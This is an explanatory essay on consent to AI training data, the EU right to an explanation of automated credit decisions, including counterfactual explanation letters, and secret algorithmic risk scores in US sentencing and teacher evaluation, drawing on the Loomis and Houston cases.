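The diary app does badly on all five. "New products" excludes almost nothing. Only the company's own staff review its updates, and it markets the score as a "wellness" feature to avoid the rules for medical devices. Nobody told the man about the retraining. He can delete the app, but he would lose two years of entries, and his recordings have already shaped the model. The terms also exclude liability for harm, although a court might refuse to enforce that.

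The app is probably not unusual. According to Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, there is almost no meaningful way to opt out of unregulated consumer apps. The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 gives European consumers some protection. A company that changes a digital service must tell its customers clearly, and they can cancel if the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way. But these rules don't cover changes that only keep the service at the standard the contract promises, and the company could argue that retraining only keeps the score accurate.

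### Consent to training

The man also gave the company his recordings. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent to the use of personal data has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, doubt that consent to AI training can meet the last three requirements. They think such consent can't easily be specific, because nobody can list what a trained model will later do, or informed, because most people could not follow how the model works even with full documentation. They also question whether it can be unambiguous, because the possible outputs are practically endless. For instance, a voice actor may agree to record audiobooks, and the resulting model could imitate the actor endorsing a politician.

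Their doubt about "unambiguous" is the weakest of the three. In the regulation, the word concerns whether a person has clearly indicated agreement. The man does that if he ticks a box beside "train the mood score on my recordings", however little he can foresee. "Specific" concerns the purpose of the processing, and "scoring mood" is a purpose, while "new products" hardly is. The company could therefore make his consent more specific by asking to use his recordings only for the mood score. But it could keep that promise only while it controlled the model, which it might later sell.

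Withdrawal is harder to fix. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, but Pistilli and Trevelin note that the influence of a person's data stays in the model after training. France's data protection authority recommends that companies periodically retrain their models to honour withdrawals, unless the effort would be disproportionate. Machine unlearning can reduce that effort. If the company splits its data into 20 parts and trains a separate model on each, deleting the man's recordings means retraining only one model, about a twentieth of the work. Retraining can't retract anything the old models have already produced.

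Even medical researchers often fail to explain clearly what happens to participants' data after they withdraw. JMIR's *Decoding Informed Consent* reports Su and colleagues' study of consent documents for clinical trials of AI. Of these documents, 44.7 per cent had no clear policy on this, 25.4 per cent let researchers keep using the data, and only 3.5 per cent gave participants a choice.

Strict rules on consent could also lead companies to stop asking. The GDPR allows other grounds for using personal data, such as a company's legitimate interests, which give people a right to object but don't require the company to ask them first. The diary company would find this route difficult, because mood scores probably count as health data, for which a commercial app would normally need explicit consent. Pistilli and Trevelin praise Apple's HealthKit, which lets users choose which health data go to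 which app and for what purpose. This gives users control over sharing, but switching off an app's access later doesn't remove anything from a model that the app's maker has already trained.

### What biobanks did

Medical researchers faced a similar problem before AI companies did. A biobank stores blood, tissue and health records for studies that nobody has designed yet. It can ask donors to consent to each study, or ask once for broad consent to a range of future research. The half a million people who joined UK Biobank between 2006 and 2010 gave broad consent to health-related research in the public interest, and UK Biobank does not ask them to approve each study.

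Other protections take the place of the missing details. Broad consent requires measures that reduce risk and continuing information for donors, according to *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent* (2025). UK Biobank removes names before it shares data, checks the purpose of each application, and lets donors withdraw and rule out any further use. A recital of the GDPR similarly accepts consent to "certain areas of scientific research" where researchers follow recognised ethical standards. A company that tunes a diary app without any ethical review would struggle to rely on that recital.

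In 2016 Nanibaa' Garrison and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of American attitudes to biobanks. Many participants objected to broad consent, but people often preferred it to narrower kinds, particularly when the samples carried no names and researchers had explained how the biobank worked. Support was higher when broad consent was the only option, but support given without an alternative is weak evidence of a preference. People from under-represented minorities were less willing to share their data, and participants in general were less willing when drug companies would have access. Donors evidently care who uses their samples, even if they don't want to approve every study.

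A broad promise can also lead to disputes. In November 2023 the Observer reported that UK Biobank had shared data with firms in the insurance sector, despite an early public assurance that it would not give insurers the data. UK Biobank replied that donors had agreed to approved health research, and that the assurance concerned information about identifiable people. Whoever was right, the donors could hold the biobank to a stated limit, but the man has no such limit to point to.

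Biobanks are a better precedent for the man's recordings than for his scores. A biobank may use a donor's blood in ways she wouldn't want, but it won't mislead her about her own health, because she doesn't consult it every evening. *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* (Barnes, Aboy and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching a digital record of planned and past uses to each sample and having a language model explain it to the donor. A similar record could list every model that a company trained on the man's voice, but he couldn't use it to check whether his mood had really dropped.

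### Permission under trusteeship

We usually infer from a person's consent that he is responsible for the outcome, but this inference fails when he consents because he relies on institutions to protect him. The man can't have accepted the risk of a faulty update that nobody had imagined, so the company should remain responsible for it. If a court finds his consent valid and therefore holds him responsible, he bears that risk while the company benefits from his permission.

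Whether the approach lowers the standard of consent depends on which standard already applies. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) explains that informed consent is a special standard for research and medicine, stricter than most legal agreements require. An app's terms are an ordinary contract, which can bind people who never read it, so adding the five protections would raise the standard for apps. In a hospital, the same protections might replace information that patients could have had, which would lower the standard.

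If a company records the man's agreement as "informed consent", the record doesn't show which users merely trusted the safeguards, just as the clinic's 1,000 signatures didn't show which patients understood the risk. If consent is permanent, the record also doesn't show how many people would refuse the service as it is now. The legal scholar Bart Custers has proposed expiry dates for consent, which would provide this information. If 3,000 of 10,000 users declined to renew after an update, a regulator would have a reason to examine the update.

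Protected consent may guard people against exploitation better than a form that hardly anyone reads, but it gives them less control over what happens. *Strong or weak consent in medical law?*, which uses organ donation as its example, instead grades consent on a scale from fully informed and voluntary agreement down to a "yes" given with limited understanding or freedom. The man's agreement would rank as weak. But a biobank donor who understood equally little might rank just as low, even though she has the protection of an independent review and he doesn't.

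"Permission under trusteeship" would make that difference clear without suggesting that the person knew the details. But a trustee must act in the beneficiary's interests, and a biobank mainly serves research that will help future patients, so "permission under independent review" describes the donor's position more accurately. "Trusteeship" would be the right word if the man had a data fiduciary, which Hugging Face's *I Clicked “I Agree”, But What Am I Really Consenting To?* describes as an intermediary with a legal duty to act in people's best interests. A fiduciary could refuse the sale of his recordings or demand a comparison of the two versions before he saw a new score.

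For the diary app as it stands, the new name would be more misleading than "consent", because it would imply that he has a guardian when he doesn't. The company could more accurately record that he accepted open-ended terms, which version he accepted and when, and whether anyone told him that his scores might change even if he didn't.

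## Explaining an automated credit decision

A phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The check came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments. The woman, called CK in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), wanted to know how it had reached its result.

Under the GDPR, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In Austria, a phone company turned down a customer, CK, for a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The company that ran the check gave her a score and told her that certain social and demographic facts about her had received "equal weighting". Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to provide meaningful information, but it went to court,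 claiming that anything more was a trade secret. The court ruled against the company in 2019, but the city authority in Vienna that had to enforce the ruling decided that the company had already told CK enough. She went back to court. The judge in the new case noticed that the score the company had sent her showed very good credit, although the check had led the phone company to turn her down, so the explanation she had received was apparently false.

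The judge appointed an expert, who said the company would have to disclose at least the data it had used about CK, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which people received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to have other scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated in the same way, so that she could check the company's account. The judge asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required all this.

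### Whether the right existed

For years scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Article 22 prohibits fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, except where a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. People can contest the permitted decisions and ask for human intervention. But the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, a non-binding passage in the preamble that guides judges. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that the regulation gives people general information about how a system works, but no right to learn why it decided their own case as it did. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that the information the regulation requires is hardly "meaningful" if people can't use it to contest a decision, so the right exists even if the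 regulation doesn't call it a right to an explanation.

A bank that bought a credit score from an agency could also tell a customer that only the agency knew how the score worked, while the agency could reply that the bank had made the decision to refuse the loan. The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if somebody else "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. The Court did not decide how much the agency must then explain.

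In February 2025, the Court held in CK's case that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism behind an automated decision worked and of the result in their case. It reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles do, that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it, so the right to contest would not protect them properly without an explanation.

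### What the Court required

A company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, briefly and in plain language. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have been an adequate explanation by itself.

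The Court also held that complexity does not relieve a company of the duty. The ruling treats the standard as a condition of using automated decisions, just as informed consent is a condition of treating patients. The judges did not say what a company should do if it can't explain its program, but its only lawful options seem to be using a program it can explain or letting a person decide.

The words "actually applied" mean that a plausible account of how such decisions usually work is not enough. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain how the check that led to the refusal differed from the favourable result it had sent CK. But the Court didn't adopt the expert's proposal to let her test the explanation against other scores. She can check that the company holds the right data about her, but she probably needs help from officials to find out whether it has described its procedure truthfully.

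If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever a trade secret was at stake, but the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow this. The procedure works well for a formula that the company understands and wants to hide, but it helps less with a neural network, because an official who receives millions of internal numbers may understand them no better than CK would.

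The right also covers only fully automated decisions, including scores that somebody else relies on heavily. If a bank employee really weighs a score against other evidence, the customer may not have this right. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. It lets people ask for an explanation of the role that certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, played in a decision, even if a person made the decision.

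### Attempts to change the European rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposed rewrite of Article 22 would have made automated decisions about contracts easier to justify, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights campaigners that opposed the change. The phone company could have defended its automated refusal more easily under the new wording. CK would still have had a right to an explanation, because that right comes from Article 15, although Article 15 relies on Article 22 to define the decisions it covers.

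The EU's national governments, negotiating in the Council, removed the rewrite from a draft in early 2026. They agreed their position on 21 October, and *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of the GDPR changes, doesn't mention Article 22. The governments do want companies to be able to refuse an access request if they can demonstrate "an abusive intention", for instance when somebody sends many near-identical requests only to cause harm. EDRi worries about broad or exploratory requests, since people often can't tell in advance what a company holds about them. A request like CK's, from somebody contesting a refusal, should pass easily. But a company could still use the clause to delay an answer, and CK's dispute had already lasted more than five years when the Court ruled.

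None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the governments. For now, the rules the Court stated in CK's case still apply.

### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. Telling her that her score was too low is not enough. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so it does not depend on what counts as fully automated.

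The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, applied this duty to complex algorithms in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It said a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't identify the specific reasons for a refusal. In a second circular in 2023, the Bureau warned lenders against ticking the nearest box on its sample form when that box doesn't match the real reason. For example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague if a lender cut somebody's credit because of particular shops they used.

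The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* list includes the 2022 circular, and the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2025) lists the 2023 circular among the 67 documents withdrawn that day. The NCLC, a consumer law centre, points out that the Bureau did not dispute the content of any of them. The general reason the Bureau gave was that it no longer wants to issue guidance, and it may reinstate some documents after a review.

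The circulars interpreted the law, which still requires lenders to give specific reasons. State regulators and private plaintiffs can still bring cases, as the law firm Venable notes in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025). An American lender that says its model is too complex to give such reasons is therefore probably breaking the law today, but the federal regulator no longer tells lenders so.

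### A loan that needed six more points

The Court of Justice suggested one way to explain a credit check. It held that the judge in Vienna could find it enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change that would have altered the outcome. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed the idea with the computer scientist Chris Russell soon after the dispute of 2017, to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time without anyone having to look inside the model.

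Suppose Ana applies for a loan, and the bank's program approves anyone with at least 46 points. It gives one point for every €1,000 of yearly income and three for every full year at the current address. It takes away one point for every €500 of card debt, and six points for living in certain districts where earlier borrowers often failed to repay. Ana earns €42,000, has lived at her address for four years, owes €4,000 and lives in one of those districts. Her score is 42 + 12 − 8 − 6 = 40, so the bank refuses. Any one of four changes would have given her the missing six points:

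| Change, with everything else the same | Size of the change | Typical difference between applicants | Size ÷ typical difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of €48,000 | €6,000 | €12,000 | 0.5 |
| Six years at her address | 2 years | 5 years | 0.4 |
| Card debt of €1,000 | €3,000 | €2,000 | 1.5 |
| A home in another district | yes or no | none | none |

The smallest change depends on how the bank compares euros with years. A common method, used in the table, divides each change by how much applicants typically differ on that measure, which makes the two extra years the smallest change. But Ana can only wait for those years to pass, and if the bank looks for the change she could make soonest, it will tell her about the debt.

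After reading this letter, the applicant could pay off €3,000 and apply again. If she owed only €1,000, she would see at once that the bank had made a mistake. The bank could write the same letter even if its program were a neural network with no readable formula, by changing one input at a time and running the program again. Other post hoc explanations estimate how much each factor mattered and may get this wrong, whereas a counterfactual reports what the program would have done.

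A true counterfactual can still leave out a lot. If the bank mentions only the debt, Ana never learns that her district lowered her score by six points, or that she would have got the loan with the same income and debt if she lived a few streets away. She also can't tell from the letter whether the bank has a good reason for the penalty. The bank chooses which change to mention, and it has a motive to avoid the one that might bring a discrimination complaint.

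The letter's advice also holds only if everything else stays the same, and often it doesn't. Suppose the bank tells Ana that she needs an income of €48,000, and she finds a job at that salary in another city. She leaves the penalised district but loses her four years at the same address, so her score is still 48 + 0 − 8 = 40. Or suppose she stays and pays off the €3,000. A year later she has 42 + 15 − 2 − 6 = 49 points, but if the bank has raised its pass mark to 50, it will refuse her again. Unless the bank promises to honour its letter for some period, the letter only describes a program that the bank may no longer use.

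An American notice would have different gaps. To find the principal reasons for a refusal, the official commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 40 points for income and 15 for time at their address, and lose 7 for debt and 2 for district, for a total of 46. Ana is 4 points behind them on district, 3 on time at her address and 1 on debt, and she is ahead on income. The bank would therefore have to list her neighbourhood first. But the commentary also lets lenders name a factor without describing how it counted against the applicant, so the notice might not mention that €3,000 less debt would have been enough. Giving her both the list and the counterfactual would tell her much more than either alone, in perhaps four sentences.

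### What developers wrote when asked to explain

A legal right to a clear explanation achieves little if the people who build the systems can't write one. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested this in two experiments with 194 students on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning. Most had some professional background, and 63 per cent had done data science in a job, an internship or research. Each spent about eight hours writing explanations for a program that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic eye disease. They had to explain both the program in general, for instance to the nurses who would use it, and an individual result, for instance to a patient.

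In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 124 students one of six versions of a policy to follow. The policy was either a single sentence or a detailed list of requirements, and its stated purpose was either to help people work with AI or to preserve people's dignity, or it had no stated purpose. Which version students received made little difference. They mostly explained what they already understood, such as the model's accuracy, and ignored much of the rest.

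In the second experiment, all 70 students received the detailed policy, and their grades depended on following it. They met more of its requirements, but only 20 per cent described which personal data the program had used, and only 47 per cent explained how to report misuse or harm. The explanations were hardly easier to understand. Across both experiments, the researchers judged that 88 per cent of the solutions would probably make no sense to somebody without training in machine learning. In the first experiment, nearly all the explanations of individual results included an image with highlighted areas, often with no instructions for reading it. One student printed a row of numbers for the top line of pixels. Only four of the explanations of individual results met the policy's requirement of an eighth-grade reading level, roughly that of a thirteen-year-old.

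A few students did well. One told the patient what the scan showed and what it could lead to, and advised them to see a specialist urgently. So the task was possible in the time available. The researchers think most students failed because they never imagined what a patient would want to know.

The experiment is limited evidence about credit. The researchers judged the explanations themselves, though two raters agreed closely on a sample, and they did not test the explanations with patients or nurses. The students had no doctors to consult. Explaining a photograph is also harder than explaining a loan, because "card debt" already means something to the applicant and a patch of pixels doesn't. This favours counterfactuals, since "you would have got the loan if you had owed €3,000 less" is easy to write and read, and a regulator could prescribe the wording.

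Students in the first experiment also assessed their own work and often claimed to have met requirements they obviously hadn't, a finding that applies more directly to banks. Vienna's city authority made a similar mistake when it accepted that Dun & Bradstreet had explained enough. A regulator who wants to know whether explanations work should show them to refused applicants and ask what they would do next.

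### Why the bank owes Ana an explanation

For the Court, the main point of an explanation is to help people contest a decision. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) gives a broader ground, which Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. This is people's interest in representing their interests and values to those who make decisions about them, and in pursuing those interests within the institutions they have to deal with. Ana needs to know the bank's rules in advance so that she can prepare, and how the bank applied them so that she can object. This goes further than Vaassen's argument that people need explanations to plan their lives, because it also covers arguing against a rule. If Ana learns about the district penalty, she can complain about it to a regulator or a newspaper without changing anything in her own finances.

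One objection is that most people whom a bank refuses have neither the time nor the skill to argue, and that a consumer organisation with statistics on thousands of applicants could represent them better. Nahar and colleagues report that people who use such systems tend not to want technical detail, and care more about whether a model is involved, which data it uses and whether outsiders have audited it. That seems true of most people most of the time. But outsiders often learn what to investigate from somebody who complains. The conflict between the company's account and its own check came out only because CK persisted.

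Banks also worry that applicants who know the rules will game them. Whether this is a problem depends on the factor. A borrower who pays off a card to get a loan has done what the bank should want. An applicant could lie about her address, but the bank can ask for proof.

In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2023), David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that people who make decisions about others owe them duties of consideration, which concern both the evidence behind a decision and the reasons for acting on it. On this view, the bank should refuse Ana only because of things that bear on whether she should get the loan, and it should have good grounds for thinking that they do. If nobody at the bank can tell what the program responds to, the bank may be failing her even if she never asks why she was refused.

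The two arguments can lead to different verdicts on the same case. Suppose the bank buys a second program that writes counterfactual letters. Ana gets an accurate letter and can act on it, so she can advocate for herself to some extent. But nobody at the bank knows why the first program refuses people, and on Grant, Behrends and Basl's view the letter doesn't make up for that. Conversely, a bank that understands its program perfectly but tells Ana nothing may have considered her case properly while leaving her unable to respond.

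Human loan officers can be opaque too, but the argument from consideration also counts against refusing a loan on a hunch. A bank's claim that its program's tested record is evidence enough is harder to answer. A good record shows that the program is usually right, but not whether the penalty on Ana's district is a fair reason to refuse her.

### Three questions about the counterfactual letter

If courts accepted a single counterfactual as a full explanation, they would redefine the standard, because "why did you refuse me?" and "what would have made you accept me?" are different questions. There is a serious case for doing so, since applicants can understand the answer and often use it, the bank can produce it for any model, and trade secrets mostly stay secret. The Court of Justice has not gone that far. It mentioned counterfactuals when it discussed what is transparent and intelligible,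 but it also requires that people can understand which of their data the company used.

If courts accepted counterfactuals as explanations, people would first draw wrong conclusions from the word "explained". A judge who hears that a bank explained its refusal will assume that the applicant knows the main grounds and could have challenged them. An applicant may also take the letter as a promise of approval if they make the changes it mentions. And since most letters would mention something the applicant could do, refusals would often look like the applicant's own fault. *The technology triad* (Hopster and Maas, 2023) argues that law and values shape each other, and gives the example of the GDPR, which redirected how the value of privacy developed after digital markets had put it under pressure. People might similarly come to think of an explanation as advice on how to satisfy the bank, and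 stop expecting the bank to justify its decision.

Refusal letters can all be true and still leave many applicants uninformed. Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 people in a year, 300 of whom live in the penalised districts. Of those 300, 120 would have got their loans without the penalty. If the bank writes to all 1,000 about income or debt, none of the 300 learns that their address counted against them. If it had to mention every change that would have been enough on its own to get the loan, the 120 would find out. The other 180 would not, because they would have been refused even without the six-point penalty, although it left them further from a loan. They would learn of it only from a list of the factors used. People would know even less if a court accepted warnings about a secret score in place of an explanation, as one American court did in a criminal sentence.

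The new standard would serve some purposes better than others. It would help applicants plan fairly well, provided the bank honoured its letters for, say, six months. It would help them find errors only in the factors the bank chose to mention. It would do little for people who want to challenge a rule, and nothing to make the bank consider its applicants properly. Adding a counterfactual to a full list of factors avoids most of these problems, and gives applicants more information than European or American lenders usually had to provide before.

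Regulators could learn more from the method than applicants do. An official with access to the program could rerun all 1,000 refused applications with only the district changed and find the 120 people the bank refused because of where they live. She would not need to understand the network or publish the formula. The Court's procedure for trade secrets already allows officials to see what a company won't show its customers, but somebody like CK usually has to complain before they look.

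## Sentencing with a secret risk score

Wisconsin's highest court accepted warnings about a secret score in place of an explanation in the case of Eric Loomis. Prosecutors in La Crosse had charged Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three, though the judge could still consider them when sentencing him.

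Corrections staff gave the judge a report on Loomis's background with a COMPAS assessment attached. COMPAS is a commercial program that scores the risk of reoffending from a person's criminal file and an interview. Three bars on a scale of one to ten show the risk of offending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

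Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the score had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

### What Loomis could check

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated the calculation as a trade secret. Loomis could see the three bars and a list of 21 questions with his answers, which recorded 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Neither he nor the judge knew how much each answer counted or how the program turned the answers into a score. A defence expert testified that the court couldn't tell whether the program was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

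Defendants in Wisconsin have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and earlier rulings had let them read the background reports that judges use. Loomis argued that he couldn't verify a score without knowing how the program produced it. The justices replied that he had the same copy of the assessment as the judge, and that he could correct wrong answers and argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong.

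That covers only mistakes in the program's inputs. If the program had given his arrests the wrong weight, the score would have been wrong even though all 21 answers were correct.

Loomis also objected that the program took his sex into account. He thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it compared men only with other men. The justices held that using gender made the scores more accurate, without finding out who was right. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the program, but the court refused over her dissent.

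### Five cautions and three limits

The justices allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores within limits. A judge may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may a score be the determinative factor in deciding whether the person can live safely under supervision outside prison. The judge must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and warn the judge that:

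- the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the program weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk;
- the program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study validating it for Wisconsin;
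- Northpointe developed the program for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it, because relying on it would violate due process. This distinction is hard to apply. Suppose a judge sends people to prison when the reasons for doing so total more than 5 points. The crime contributes 3 points, the defendant's record 2 and the score 1. The score is the smallest reason, but without it the defendant would get probation. A factor that is never allowed to change the outcome cannot affect a sentence, and defendants have good reason to contest one that sometimes does.

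The justices avoided this problem because the sentencing judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. They concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. He may well have been right, but a judge's defence of his own sentence is weak evidence of what influenced it.

The U.S. Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views on *Loomis* in March 2017 and refused to hear the case that June. A refusal does not endorse the lower court's ruling, so *Loomis* binds only Wisconsin courts.

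Such scores are still widely used. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections uses COMPAS to inform decisions from arrest to discharge. The US Justice Department's 2025 list of its AI systems includes programs that predict misconduct by new prisoners and reoffending by current ones, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. Some men's prisons in Michigan planned to start a trial in December 2026 of software that sorts prisoners into five security levels, a job that staff committees used to do. The Russian-language *Мичиган запускает ИИ-алгоритм для сортировки заключённых по уровню опасности* (2026) reports that the state says the software will improve predictions of violence by about 30 per cent but hasn't disclosed the data behind that figure. The same article describes a Louisiana program that rated a blind 70-year-old man in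 a wheelchair, with a clean disciplinary record, as a moderate risk, which automatically barred him from parole. The limits in *Loomis* apply to sentencing, so they would not have helped him even in Wisconsin.

### A secret that a rule could end

COMPAS was opaque mainly because its owner kept it secret, and a rule can remove that kind of opacity. When Wisconsin chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012, it could have refused to buy any program whose formula the seller would not publish.

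Secrecy would be easier to defend if the secret method predicted much better than public ones. In *Loomis*, Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests did as well as COMPAS.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, recruited people online, gave them short descriptions of real defendants, and asked whether each would reoffend within two years. The pooled answers of these untrained people were right in 67 per cent of cases, against 65.2 per cent for COMPAS, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). A formula using only age and the number of previous convictions also matched COMPAS.

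The company, by then called equivant, objected that COMPAS predicts risk from six inputs, not the 137 that Dressel and Farid counted, and that most of the 137 assess what help a person needs. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant also suspected that Dressel and Farid had tested their two-factor formula on the data they used to build it, which would make the formula look more accurate than it is. But if COMPAS predicts risk from only six inputs, publishing and explaining them would be fairly easy.

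Later work qualified the finding about untrained people. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the original experiment had made the task too easy. Its participants saw only a few highly relevant facts, learned after each guess whether they were right, and judged a group in which nearly half reoffended. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and varied these conditions. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for the Florida defendants whom COMPAS had scored.

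| Who or what made the prediction | Any new arrest (48% of defendants) | Arrest for a violent crime (11% of defendants) |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65 | 89 |
| Simple formula using the facts shown to participants | 68 | 89 |
| Untrained people told after each guess if they were right | 64 | 83 |
| Untrained people told nothing | 62 | 60 |
| Guessing that nobody will be arrested | 52 | 89 |

The untrained people did badly when the outcome was rare and nobody corrected them, because they greatly overestimated the risk. Judges work in similar conditions, since they seldom learn what became of the people they sentenced. But accuracy alone can be a poor measure, because assuming that nobody would commit a violent crime was as accurate as COMPAS (last row). Lin and colleagues therefore also tested how well each method ranked people by risk. For one group of offenders, scored with a different commercial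 tool, they gave participants fuller information about each person. The half that participants rated riskiest included 58 per cent of those who later returned to prison. The half rated riskiest by the tool included 74 per cent, and the half rated riskiest by the researchers' own formula included 80 per cent.

There is a good case for giving judges a statistical prediction, but a much weaker one for keeping it secret, because the simple formula equalled or beat the commercial program in each of these comparisons. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution. Many of these studies use records that the news organisation ProPublica collected in Florida, and Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in how ProPublica had compiled its data on reoffending within two years.

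Secrecy also misled the program's critics. ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants even after it allowed for their criminal records and sex, but its analysis relied on a guess about how COMPAS treats age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, partly reconstructed the formula and concluded that ProPublica had guessed wrongly, so its finding didn't follow. The scores also didn't seem to depend on age in the way Northpointe's documents described. Rudin and colleagues can't confirm their reconstruction either, because only the company knows the formula.

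The usual defence of trade secrets is that companies won't invest in a product that rivals can copy. Rudin and colleagues accept this for most products, but point out that academics already build equally accurate public models for courts at no charge, some simple enough for a judge to memorise.

Publishing a formula would not answer every objection to using one. In *Sentenced by Algorithm* (2021), the federal judge Jed Rakoff writes that it seems wrong to give people longer sentences for crimes they haven't committed, no matter how those crimes are predicted. But a defendant who can see that the formula adds points for youth can at least dispute whether youth should count against him.

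### The Houston teachers

A federal court took a stricter view of secrecy the year after *Loomis*. Houston's school district rated teachers partly with a program, made by the software company SAS, that compared their pupils' progress in standardised tests with the state average. The district wanted to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Nine teachers and their union sued.

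SAS kept its calculations secret even from the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would have, and still couldn't reproduce the scores. The district admitted that mistakes could happen but would not promptly correct one, because rerunning the analysis would cost money and might change every other teacher's score.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas relied on a case about two air traffic controllers. They had lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine, and the samples had been destroyed, so they could not have them retested. An appeals court had ruled that due process entitled them to do their own test, and Smith thought the same principle protected the teachers.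 He agreed with Houston that it couldn't force SAS to reveal its secrets, but held that "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district could comply by dropping the policy, just as a doctor who can't explain a treatment can decline to give it.

Smith's ruling only allowed the claim to go to trial, and the two sides settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. Smith rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores measured teaching too poorly to be rational, writing that governments may use "blunt tools". The teachers' strongest complaint was therefore that they couldn't check the scores, whatever their quality.

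Some differences between the cases help explain the results. Loomis could check his own answers, while the teachers couldn't see most of the test results behind their scores. His lawyer also conceded that he wouldn't have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But Houston, like Wisconsin, claimed that the score was only one factor. Smith rejected that claim after looking at the district's targets for removing teachers, whereas the Wisconsin justices accepted the sentencing judge's own account. It is hard to see why a defendant facing prison should be less able to check a score than a teacher facing dismissal.

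### Warning in place of explanation

Wisconsin's warnings go to the judge, whereas an explanation would also have gone to Loomis. A defence lawyer can use the warnings to argue that COMPAS scores in general deserve little weight, and she can still correct a wrong answer on the questionnaire. But she can't show that the program miscalculated her client's score or penalised him for something irrelevant. Americans who are refused a credit card are entitled to more specific reasons than these warnings provide.

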